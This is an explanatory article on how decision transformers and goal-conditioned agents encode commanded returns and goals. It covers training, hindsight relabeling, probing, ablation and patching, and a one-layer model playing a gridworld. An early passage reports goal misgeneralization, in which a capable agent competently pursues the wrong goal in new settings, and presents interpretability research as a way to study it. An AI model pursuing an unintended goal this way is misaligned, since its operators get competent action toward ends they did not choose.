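# How decision transformers and goal-conditioned agents represent their goals and target returns

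## How outcome-conditioned models are built and trained

Outcome-conditioned models are neural networks that take the current situation and the result the user wants as inputs, and output an action. The result may be a total score to earn or a state to reach, such as a particular square in a maze. Researchers use these models mostly for games, simulated robots and other tasks that require a sequence of decisions.

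A user can set a target of 90 points in the video game Breakout, and the model will play for roughly that score. A user can also name a square, and the model will go there. Inside the network, the instruction may select one of several styles of play in the training data, or it may feed into a calculation of where the remaining points are and how to get them. These two processes can produce similar behavior.

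Safety researchers want to know whether the target is merely an input or a goal that the network computes with, because the answer bears on how a system behaves in situations its training did not cover. If the target is merely an input, an operator can change it and expect the behavior to change accordingly. A goal that the network computes with may generalize in other, sometimes unwelcome, ways. In a known failure called goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. Such an agent may be worse than one that simply fails, because it applies its skills to the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any learned system, provided that the system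 could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) proposed studying such questions in the decision transformer, one kind of outcome-conditioned model, because it is small, plays simple games and simulates goal-directedness. The word "simulates" leaves open whether anything inside the model should be called a goal.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

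Outcome-conditioned models are described in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t (for example, the position of everything on a board), takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, a number that may be zero or negative. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards. The decision transformer computes this sum without the discount factor that many algorithms use to shrink distant rewards. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions.

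Most reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest expected return. Many do this by learning a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or a Q-function, which estimates it for a given state and action. The decision transformer instead takes the return as an input and learns to predict which action went with it in the data.

### The decision transformer

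*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing actions as predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model does with text. It uses the offline setting, where the learner gets a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try out actions itself. Earlier work on upside-down reinforcement learning had also trained networks to predict actions from a target return. Chen and colleagues added the transformer and its long sequences.

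The recordings first need labels. For every step of every trajectory the training code works out the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Suppose a recorded three-step episode had rewards of 2, 0 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The label at step 1 includes rewards the player had not yet received, so it can be computed only after the episode ends.

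The code then arranges the trajectory as repeating triples of return-to-go, state and action (R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, and so on). If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, researchers use the term "observation" instead of "state". Each item is one token, the unit that a transformer processes. The network receives the last K time steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for three of their four Atari games and K = 50 for Pong.

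During training the network predicts the action a_t at the position of the state token s_t. A causal mask hides all later tokens, so that this position can draw on R_t, s_t and everything before them but not on a_t itself. The loss compares the prediction with the action in the recording. Where actions are continuous quantities it is the squared error, and where they come from a short list it is the cross-entropy, averaged over the time steps:

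L = −(1/K) Σ_t log π(a_t | R_1, s_1, a_1, …, R_t, s_t)

The loss has no term for predicting the next state or the next return. Chen and colleagues mention that one could add such predictions, but that good performance did not require them. A decision transformer therefore learns about the consequences of its actions only if this helps it predict the recorded action.

At run time there is no finished episode to sum over, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. This number is the commanded return. The network outputs an action, the environment yields a reward and a new state, and the surrounding code subtracts the one from the target:

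R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t

The returns-to-go in the recordings follow the same equation, since each label is the previous one minus the reward in between. The difference is that at run time the user can choose any starting number. Suppose a user commands a return of 6 and the run brings the same rewards as the recorded episode above.

| Step | Reward | Return-to-go in the recording | Return-to-go at run time |
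|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After the end | – | 0 | 1 |

The labels in a recording always count down to 0, but the run with the commanded return of 6 ends with one point unearned. Nothing in the loop checks whether the target is achievable, so at step 3 the network received a 4 alongside a state from which perhaps no recorded player ever earned more than 3.

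A return-conditioned model can do better than imitating the average behavior in its training data, as Chen and colleagues showed with a small example. They generated random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from a goal node and 0 at the goal, so a walk's return-to-go was minus the number of steps it still needed. They trained a transformer on these walks and then biased it toward the highest returns. It produced shortest paths, even though its training data included no expert demonstrations.

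The benchmark results date from 2021 and are no longer current. Trained on 1 percent of a large Atari dataset, the decision transformer was competitive with Conservative Q-Learning, then a leading value-based method, on three of four games. It was far behind on the fourth, Qbert, scoring 15.1 against 104.2 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. For a commanded return of 90 in Breakout, about the best in the data, Chen and colleagues report a raw score of 76.9, give or take 27.3.

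Two other experiments test more directly what the commanded return does. In the first, the achieved return rose with the commanded return over a wide range, almost one for one in Pong and in two simulated locomotion tasks. In Seaquest, there was some extrapolation beyond the best recorded episode. The second experiment compared the decision transformer with a network that has no return input and imitates only the best part of the data. On the simulated robots, imitating the top 10 percent worked just as well, with an average score of 56.7 against the decision transformer's 56.1. In Breakout, where data was scarce, the same method scored 28.5 against the decision transformer's 267.5. The robot results are consistent with a network that uses the return to select a slice of its training data to imitate. The Breakout result suggests that the decision transformer also learned from episodes outside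 that slice.

### Goals and hindsight relabeling

A goal-conditioned policy takes a state s and a goal g and computes an action, a = π(s, g). The goal is often a complete state to reach, but it can be a single property of the state, such as the position of a box on a table.

Such a policy is hard to train because useful feedback is scarce. The agent usually gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and early in training it practically never does. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is some other row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so an agent that acts at random will receive only −1 and can't tell better episodes from worse ones.

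The goal g influences which actions the agent takes but not what those actions lead to, so a trajectory that failed to reach g still shows how to reach the states it passed through. "Hindsight Experience Replay" compares this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been a little further to the right. The training code therefore stores each step of an episode with its original goal and again with a substitute goal, recomputing the reward to match. In the simplest version, the substitute is the state in which the episode ended. With this technique, called hindsight relabeling, a standard Q-learning network solved the bit-flipping problem for up to 50 bits, compared with only 13 without it.

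*GCHR* (2025) writes the substitute goals available at step t as {φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}, where φ maps a state to the goal it achieves. Relabeling with these goals requires φ and an algorithm that can learn from trajectories the policy would not have produced. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes hindsight replay as still the most common form of relabeling, and explains that the relabeled trajectories have this problem because the policy would generally have acted differently under the substitute goal.

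In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) train a goal-conditioned policy without a value function. They relabel each trajectory with the states it actually reached, an idea they credit to Kaelbling (1993). For any step t and later step t + h, they treat a_t as the correct action for getting from s_t to s_{t+h} in h steps, and they train the policy to imitate it. If an agent told to reach square D instead moves from A to B to C and stops, its first move still serves as an example of getting from A to B in one step and from A to C in two, and its second move shows how to get from B to C. A trajectory of T states yields T(T − 1)/2 such examples. The improved policy then collects new trajectories, and the process repeats. The objective depends only on whether the agent is at the goal when time runs out, so detours count as much as direct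 paths and training doesn't particularly favor short routes.

The decision transformer's labels are made the same way, but with a number instead of a state. In both cases, the training code records the actual outcome as if it had been the requested one.

Goal-conditioned policies can use architectures other than transformers. Andrychowicz and colleagues used plain multilayer networks and appended the goal to the state, so the first layer could combine the two. For their robot arm, they supplied the target's position relative to the gripper, so the input already contained part of the comparison between the arm's current and desired positions.

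### Inside the transformer

In a decision transformer, the commanded return has its own token, which the network first turns into a vector called an embedding. Since a return-to-go is a single number, the linear layer that embeds it in effect multiplies one learned vector by that number and adds an offset. A normalization step follows. States have a separate linear layer, or a convolutional network if they are images. All the tokens of a time step also get a learned vector that marks which step it is.

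From then on, every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, so layers can keep different pieces of information in different directions.

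Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, reads from the residual streams at its own and earlier positions and writes to the current one. In symbols, the head at position i adds

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The shares add up to one, and the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector made from x_i with a "key" vector made from each x_j. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are two separable operations: the queries and keys settle where the head attends, and W_O W_V settles what it copies from there. A head at the state token might attend to the return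 token just before it and copy out the size of the target. Another head might attend to the same token just as strongly and copy nothing that affects the action. A map of attention weights would show no difference between them, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the general warning that such maps show where information may flow but not always what it is or whether the output depends on it.

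A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer follows each attention layer. It is a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately and can combine the information attention has gathered there, such as a large remaining target and a coin on the left. MLP layers are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models because they had made too little progress in understanding them, and five years later Sawant and Krejčí still describe them as opaque.

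The network predicts the action from the residual stream at the state token, after the last layer. The stream at that position starts with the embedding of the state and its time step, but not the commanded return. Only attention moves information between positions, so within a single prediction the commanded return can affect the action only if a head, or a chain of heads, carries it from a return token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one head added, remove or replace it, and observe the effect on the action.

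## What it can mean for a model to represent its goal

If removing an attention head changes the action, the head matters to the action. Whether the model represents its goal is a further question. People who agree on every fact about the network can still answer it differently, because the phrase covers four claims:

1. The target is readable. A researcher can recover it from the network's activations.
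2. The target affects the action. Changing the activations that carry it changes what the model does.
3. The network combines the target with the state. It computes something that depends on both, such as the distance to the goal or the next subgoal.
4. The computation covers future steps. The network works out states or actions that lie ahead, and the result changes the present action.

Each claim can be true without the next. A network might copy the goal into its residual stream but never use it. It might use the goal only to choose among memorized routes. Or it might compute the direction of the goal without planning past the next move.

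*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the different senses of "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Some researchers apply the word to any internal state that carries information about the world. Others require the information to be useful and in a format the system could exploit. Still others require that the system actually use it. For example, a rat searching a maze for food may have brain activity that tracks the texture of the walls. This information makes no difference to the search, but it would matter if the rat wanted to climb out. Baker and colleagues don't choose between the senses, since each serves a different kind of research. In the loosest sense, every outcome-conditioned model trivially represents its target, because the target is one of its inputs.

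The philosopher Harding proposes stricter criteria, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies to neural networks. Activations represent a property only if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The condition still helps distinguish the claims above, because a stored copy of the goal can be wrong only about what the user asked for, whereas a stored distance can be wrong about the maze.

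### Three programs in one maze

Consider a small maze with two walls in the middle:

```
A  B  C  D
E  ■  ■  F
G  H  I  J
```

An agent always starts at A, and in training its goal is D, G or J. Three programs could control it.

The lookup table holds a list of moves for each training goal: right, right, right for D; down, down for G; right, right, right, down, down for J. At step n, it makes the nth move on the current goal's list. The goal here is a behavior selector, an input that picks one of several action patterns learned from data, and the table doesn't compute the consequences of its moves.

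The coordinate rule moves the agent horizontally until its column matches the goal's, then vertically until the rows match, without accounting for walls. The rule is reactive, meaning that it maps any state and goal to an action without computing future steps.

The breadth-first search labels the goal 0, the open squares next to it 1, their unlabeled neighbors 2, and so on until it reaches the agent. The agent then moves to the neighboring square with the lowest label, choosing the horizontal move if two squares tie, and the program searches again. This is planning because the program computes future states or actions before acting, and the result changes the action.

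All three programs make the same moves for D, G and J, so we can't tell them apart by watching them on the training tasks, but four other tests can help.

| Test | Lookup table | Coordinate rule | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal F | Has no list to play | Arrives in 4 moves | Arrives in 4 moves |
| New wall at C, goal D | Gets stuck at B | Gets stuck at B | Goes down from A and arrives in 7 moves |
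| Goal changes from D to G when the agent is at B | Moves down into a wall | Goes left, down, down | Goes left, down, down |
| Researcher deletes C from the search's records, agent at A, goal D | Has no such record | Has no such record | Goes down, although C is open |

The new goal and the change of goal distinguish the lookup table from the other two programs, and the new wall distinguishes the search from the coordinate rule. The choice of new goal also matters, because with H instead of F, the coordinate rule would move right to B and then push against the wall below it.

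Both success and failure on these behavioral tests can mislead. A bigger table, with an entry for every pair of square and goal, would handle the change of goal without planning, and one that also covered every arrangement of walls would get around the new wall. Conversely, a program that searched once at the start and then followed its plan without updating it would still go to D after the goal had changed, even though it had planned. Whether success at enough goals can rule out every such table is a separate theoretical question.

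The last test is whether changing a record inside the program about a later step changes the present move. With the agent at A and the goal at D, the search normally labels C with 1, B with 2 and A with 3, so the agent moves right. If a researcher deletes C as soon as the search has labeled it, the labels can spread only the long way round, through F, J, I, H, G and E. A then gets a 7, and the agent moves down. Deleting C, which is two moves away, has changed the present move, so the search passes. Changing the coordinate rule's intermediate values, such as the three-column distance from A to D, would also alter the move, but none of those values refers to a square further along the route. Researchers have found plans that pass this kind of test in agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

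In all three programs, the goal is readable and affects the action. Only the coordinate rule and the search combine it with the agent's position, and only the search covers future steps. If a program stored the goal but always moved right, the goal would be readable but would not affect the action.

### What a probe can show

A trained network has no labeled records, so researchers have to find them. The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the activations. A linear probe computes

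ŷ = W h + b

where h is the activation vector and ŷ is the predicted quantity. The researcher fits W and b on examples with known answers, keeps the network itself fixed, and measures the accuracy on new examples.

Decoding the target from an outcome-conditioned model proves almost nothing, because the target is an input. In a decision transformer, a probe can recover the commanded return, at least approximately, from its token embedding before any attention layer has run. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in a language model. A probe that identified which task the input posed scored 1.000 at each of 32 layers, so its scores gave no indication of where the network used that information.

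Decoding the commanded return at the state token is slightly more interesting, because attention has to move it there. However, a probe may instead learn to predict the return from the state, since a recorded game with a high score and little time left usually has a predictable return-to-go. Researchers can remove this correlation by running the model on the same state with many different commanded returns.

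Decoding a quantity that depends on both state and target is more informative, provided that the probe could not have computed it alone. The signed difference between two columns is a linear function of two inputs, so a linear probe could compute it from activations that only store the two positions side by side. Path length around walls is harder to compute from the positions. In the maze above, B is only two rows above H but four moves away. If a linear probe gets such cases right in mazes it was not fitted on, and the same probe fails on the raw inputs, the network has probably done part of the computation.

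This inference is weaker when the probe is more powerful. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They therefore proposed a control task. In their experiments on ELMo, an early language model, the real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

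| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

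*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because their fixed random labels make them so unlike language that the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode anything that helps with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, which penalizes the probe's complexity.

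Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties that do not belong to single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one adaptation. Its probes predicted whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the correct labels among states at the same position, and probes trained on the unshuffled labels still did better. The same control would suit a decision transformer, where returns-to-go tend to fall as the episode goes on. Shuffling them within each time step would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the time step alone.

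Evidence that a network represents future steps needs a similar check. A probe can decode future positions from a network that does not plan, because regular behavior makes those positions predictable from the present state and goal. For example, the lookup table computes nothing about the future, but anyone who knows that the goal is D and the agent is at A can predict that it will be at C in two moves.

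### Information that a network has but does not use

Even when a probe succeeds, the rest of the network may not use the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the correct answer 73.9 percent of the time on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

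*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the output of an image model trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens did change the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent or unused.

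### Changing activations

To find out whether an activation matters, researchers use a causal intervention: they change the activation and observe whether behavior changes as predicted.

Ablation removes something. A researcher can set a head's output to zero or to its average, or erase only the direction w that a probe has found:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing a direction changes the action, the network probably relied on the information in it. But any damage can change an action, so the researcher needs to compare the result with that of removing a random direction. If the action doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses that unchanged performance does not establish that the information was unused.

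Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another run. In the maze, a researcher could run a network at A with goal G and copy an activation from that run into one at A with goal D. If the network now moves down instead of right, the activation made the difference. One common measure of the effect is

(M_patched − M_original) / (M_source − M_original)

where M is, for instance, how strongly the network favors down over right. A value near 1 means that the patch reproduced the behavior of the source run, and a value near 0 means that it did little.

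Suppose a researcher copies an activation from one run into another, and the agent, which is at A, moves down toward the goal G. The activation might carry the goal, or just the decision to move down. The researcher can distinguish these by copying the same activation into a run where the agent is at B, to the right of A and directly above a wall. The agent should move left, toward A, if the activation carries the goal, but will move down into the wall if it carries only the decision. Patches between different states are therefore more informative than patches between different goals in the same state.

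Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the average difference between two sets of runs, such as those with high and low commanded returns:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the agent then plays for more points, the direction v affects behavior. This supports the second claim but says little about the third or fourth, since steering the lookup table's goal would also change its route. Barez and colleagues add that one vector can alter several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

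A maze study shows how far the results of probing and ablation can diverge. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examined a 27-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises two internal states, one fast and one slow, as it draws a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Linear probes could decode walls and free squares from the earliest states. Their accuracy at detecting whether the start connected to the goal, and whether the path was valid, rose gradually to about 90 percent at the last step, as one would expect if the network computed the path from its inputs. But ablating the directions the probes found did no more harm than ablating random ones.

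Patching gave a different result. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state with one from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth step onward. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step, although probes could decode the path from both states. The fast state evidently affects the path, but the probes had not isolated the part responsible. A switch to the other maze's path would be stronger evidence than a fall in valid paths, which damage alone could cause.

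The results also depended on the behavioral measure. Ablating the slow state at every step barely changed accuracy on individual squares but cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, because a few wrong squares are enough to make a path invalid.

Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a component is necessary for a behavior, whether it is sufficient when everything else is replaced, and whether it affects that behavior more than it affects other behaviors. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior and rarely meets every standard. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) likewise reports that few neuroscience studies cover all the relations that make up good evidence of representation, so the strong cases combine several studies.

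### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Suppose the network stores the goal's column and row separately, and a researcher combines the column from a run with goal G with the row from a run with goal D. The result is A, the starting square, which was never a goal in training. The network's response to A may reveal little about how it handles D or G.

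Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a simple version of this. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining one coordinate from one point with the other coordinate from another can produce a point as far as √2·r from the center, outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods, including patching along the average difference between two groups, moved activations outside their natural range in practice.

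Some departures from normal activations are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps the added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the computation continues as before. Other departures activate pathways that are normally inactive. For research on goals, the worrying case is a patch that produces the predicted action through such a pathway, because it appears to confirm a mechanism the network does not use. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training the intervention to keep activations near their natural range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations far from normal ones and checks whether they account for much of the effect.

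Changing the input goal from D to G avoids the problem because both goals appeared in training. Changing the commanded return avoids it less reliably, because an unachievable target may produce activations as different from those in training as a bad activation patch does.

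## The commanded return in a one-layer decision transformer

Bloom and Colognese studied a decision transformer so small that one can list every route from the commanded return to the action. It has one layer, two attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and it chooses among three actions.

### The game and the recordings

The model plays Dynamic Obstacles, a game from Minigrid, a Python package of small grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it succeeds by reaching a green square that always sits in the same corner. Balls move around the grid at random. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1, and running out of time earns 0. The reward for reaching the green square shrinks with time. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page gives it as

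1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

With a maximum of 300 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 steps earns a return of 0.94, and one that arrives after 100 earns 0.70. A return of 1 would require arriving in zero steps, so Bloom used 0.90 as the high target.

The green square is part of the environment, and the target that the user supplies is the return. The model receives the same return at every step because the game gives all its reward at the end.

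Bloom collected training data by training an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and storing the episodes it produced along the way. This was quicker than sampling from agents of chosen skill levels, but it gave an uneven spread of returns. Many successful episodes earned around 0.8, few earned a low positive return, and none fell between −1 and 0.

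Bloom tried models with zero, one or two layers, two or four heads, widths of 32 to 128, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The model that most consistently performed well had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a single time step of context, so it sees only the current return and the current state. In an example training command in Bloom's code documentation, a model of this shape has an MLP with 256 neurons. Bloom removed layer normalization and the squashing functions that the original design applies to the embeddings, which made more of the network linear and easier to analyze. He also kept training long after the loss had stopped falling, hoping that a penalty on large weights would favor a general solution over a memorized one.

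### Three behaviors and an S-shaped curve

To test whether the model achieved the commanded return, Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of commanded returns and plotted the average result. The plot was S-shaped, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would give a straight line. At −1 the model reliably failed, at 0 it usually survived until time ran out, and near 0.9 it reliably reached the green square. Between 0 and 0.9, its average return exceeded the commanded one. For example, a command of 0.3 produced an average closer to 0.8.

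Errors on commands between −1 and 0 are not very informative, because the training data contains no such returns. Errors on low positive commands are more informative. To earn 0.70 under a 300-step limit, the agent has to deliberately delay and arrive at step 100. Bloom thought the random obstacles made this difficult. A commenter objected that random delays should average out, leaving the model right on average even if individual episodes missed. Bloom replied that this might hold with unlimited data, but low positive returns were rare in the recordings, and training probably penalizes arriving at the wrong time much less than confusing success with failure. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, he reports a similar pattern for a later three-layer model, which distinguished success from failure but had not learned how the return depends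 on the time taken.

The three commands that work produce three combinations of behavior:

| Behavior | Return −1 | Return 0 | Return 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids obstacles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the green square | Yes | Yes | No |

The first entry is odd because the model avoids walls even when the user commands a return of −1, although walking into a wall earns −1 just as surely as walking into a ball. A program that worked out which actions lead to a return of −1 would have no reason to avoid walls.

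### From the return token to the action

The network ends by giving each action a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so Bloom tracked a difference, the score for moving forward minus the score for turning right. The scores for left and right rose and fell together, so this one difference captures most of the choice. It equals the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector d, the forward-over-right direction. Because the stream is a sum, the difference splits into four parts:

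forward − right = d·x_S + d·h₀ + d·h₁ + d·m

Here x_S is the embedded state (including its time step), h₀ and h₁ are the outputs of the two heads, and m is the output of the MLP. The commanded return affects h₀, h₁ and m, but not x_S.

For a commanded return R, the return token is

x_R = R·u + c

where u is one learned vector and c collects the offset and the time step. Bloom found that d·u is about 1.13. At a return of 0.90 the R·u part of the token therefore favors moving forward by about 1.02, at −1 it opposes it by 1.13, and at 0 it drops out. The corresponding product for right over left is only −0.16, so the return hardly bears on which way to turn.

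These figures describe what the token would contribute if a head copied it unchanged into the residual stream at the state token. An actual head first multiplies it by W_O W_V, which can shrink the contribution or reverse its sign, so the 1.13 is only indirect evidence of the return's effect on the action.

The return can also influence how much a head reads from the return token in the first place. The following is a derivation from the architecture, using the attention formula of Elhage and colleagues, and not one of Bloom's findings. At the state token, each head divides its attention between two tokens, the return and the state. Write M for the product W_Qᵀ W_K of the head's query and key matrices, with any scaling included. The two attention scores are

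e_R = x_Sᵀ M x_R and e_S = x_Sᵀ M x_S

and the share of attention that goes to the return is

A_R = exp(e_R) / (exp(e_R) + exp(e_S)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e_R − e_S)))

Substituting R·u + c for x_R gives

e_R − e_S = a·R + b, with a = x_Sᵀ M u and b = x_Sᵀ M (c − x_S)

Neither a nor b depends on the return, so in any given state the share of attention on the return token is a logistic function of the commanded return, with its midpoint at R = −b/a. This function acts as a soft threshold on the return, and its position and steepness depend on the state. If a is 10 and b is −2.5 in some state, for example, the midpoint is 0.25, and the head gives the return token 8 percent of its attention at a return of 0, 92 percent at 0.5 and over 99 percent at 0.9.

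Layer normalization would rescale the return token, so the score would no longer grow in proportion to R. A longer context would add terms to the sum in the denominator.

Along the forward-over-right direction, the head then contributes

d·h = A_R (p·R + q) + (1 − A_R) s

where p, q and s are the products of d with W_O W_V u, W_O W_V c and W_O W_V x_S. The return enters twice, once in the split and once in the amount copied. If a is positive and a user commands a return far above anything in the recordings, the split settles near 1 while p·R keeps growing. The model may then push harder in the same direction without any calculation of how to earn more. This bears on the extrapolation that Chen and colleagues saw in Seaquest. When a commenter raised it, Bloom said that an earlier model of his had seemed to extrapolate too, but he suspected coincidence, since some functions from return to behavior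 happen to continue sensibly beyond the data.

The derivation shows only that the heads could act as switches. This logistic function may explain the S-shaped calibration curve, but the step that turns scores into probabilities also produces thresholds, and a training set whose returns cluster at a few values could too.

### Removing the heads and the MLP

Bloom ablated each component in turn by replacing its output with its average. Setting the output to zero gave similar results.

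| Component removed | Situation | Return | Probability of moving forward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Facing the green square from above | −1 | About 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | Facing an obstacle | 0.90 | About 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Facing the green square from the left | −1 | About 0 | 0.88 |

In each case, the agent does not move forward when the model is intact but does when one component is removed. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the green square at low returns but does not make it more likely to enter at high ones. Head 1 stops it from hitting obstacles at returns of 0 and above but does not steer it into them at −1. Both heads suppress forward movement, which is driven mostly by the state embedding.

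Avoiding the green square depends on head 0 if the agent comes from above and on the MLP if it comes from the left. The model seems to have learned separate responses to two views that call for the same action. If it had a single rule, such as "stay off the green square when the return is low", we would expect the same component to matter from both sides.

The effects are large, but some are less convincing than others. With head 0 removed, the model still assigned a probability of 0.24 to turning right and 0.28 to turning left, so the ablation spread probability across the actions more than it produced a strong preference for going forward. Each ablation also removes one of only three components, and Bloom reports no comparison with random damage of similar size.

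The neat division of labor surprised both Bloom and a commenter who already believed that different contexts activate different learned behaviors. Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models. Ablation studies of language models have found heads that specialize, but also, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes, massive redundancy among them. A network with only two heads has little room for such redundancy.

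### Why walls are easy and obstacles are hard

The model receives a 7 × 7 patch of the grid in front of the agent. Minigrid encodes each square as three numbers, for the object's type, color and state (such as whether a door is open), though state never matters in this game. Bloom fed these numbers directly into a linear layer. An empty square has object code 1, a wall 2, a ball 6 and the green square 8. These codes are arbitrary labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities, so in the object channel a ball contributes three quarters as much as a green square in the same position.

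For the square directly in front of the agent, the weight on the object code is 0.27 along the forward-over-right direction, and the weight on the color code is −0.742. Bloom multiplied these out:

| Square in front | Object code | Color code | Contribution to forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
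| Green square | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

The embedding alone steers the agent strongly away from walls and slightly toward the green square, but barely toward or away from obstacles. It steers away from walls because their color, gray, has a large color code. Since this effect does not depend on the return, it may also explain why the agent still avoids walls when the user commands a return of −1.

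The same two weights determine the contributions of four kinds of square, so a change that corrects one contribution can distort another. To make an obstacle contribute −2 while leaving the object weight at 0.27, training would have to lower the color weight to −1.81. That would cut the green square's contribution from 1.42 to 0.35. Early versions of the model avoided the green square as well as the obstacles until Bloom showed them the last steps of episodes more often during training. A one-hot encoding removes the conflict by giving each type of object its own input and therefore its own weight. Bloom later said that he had repeated the work with a better encoding and got mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

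The calculation covers one of the 49 squares. Many others also have sizable weights, so the sums show a tendency of the embedding but do not fully account for the model's decision.

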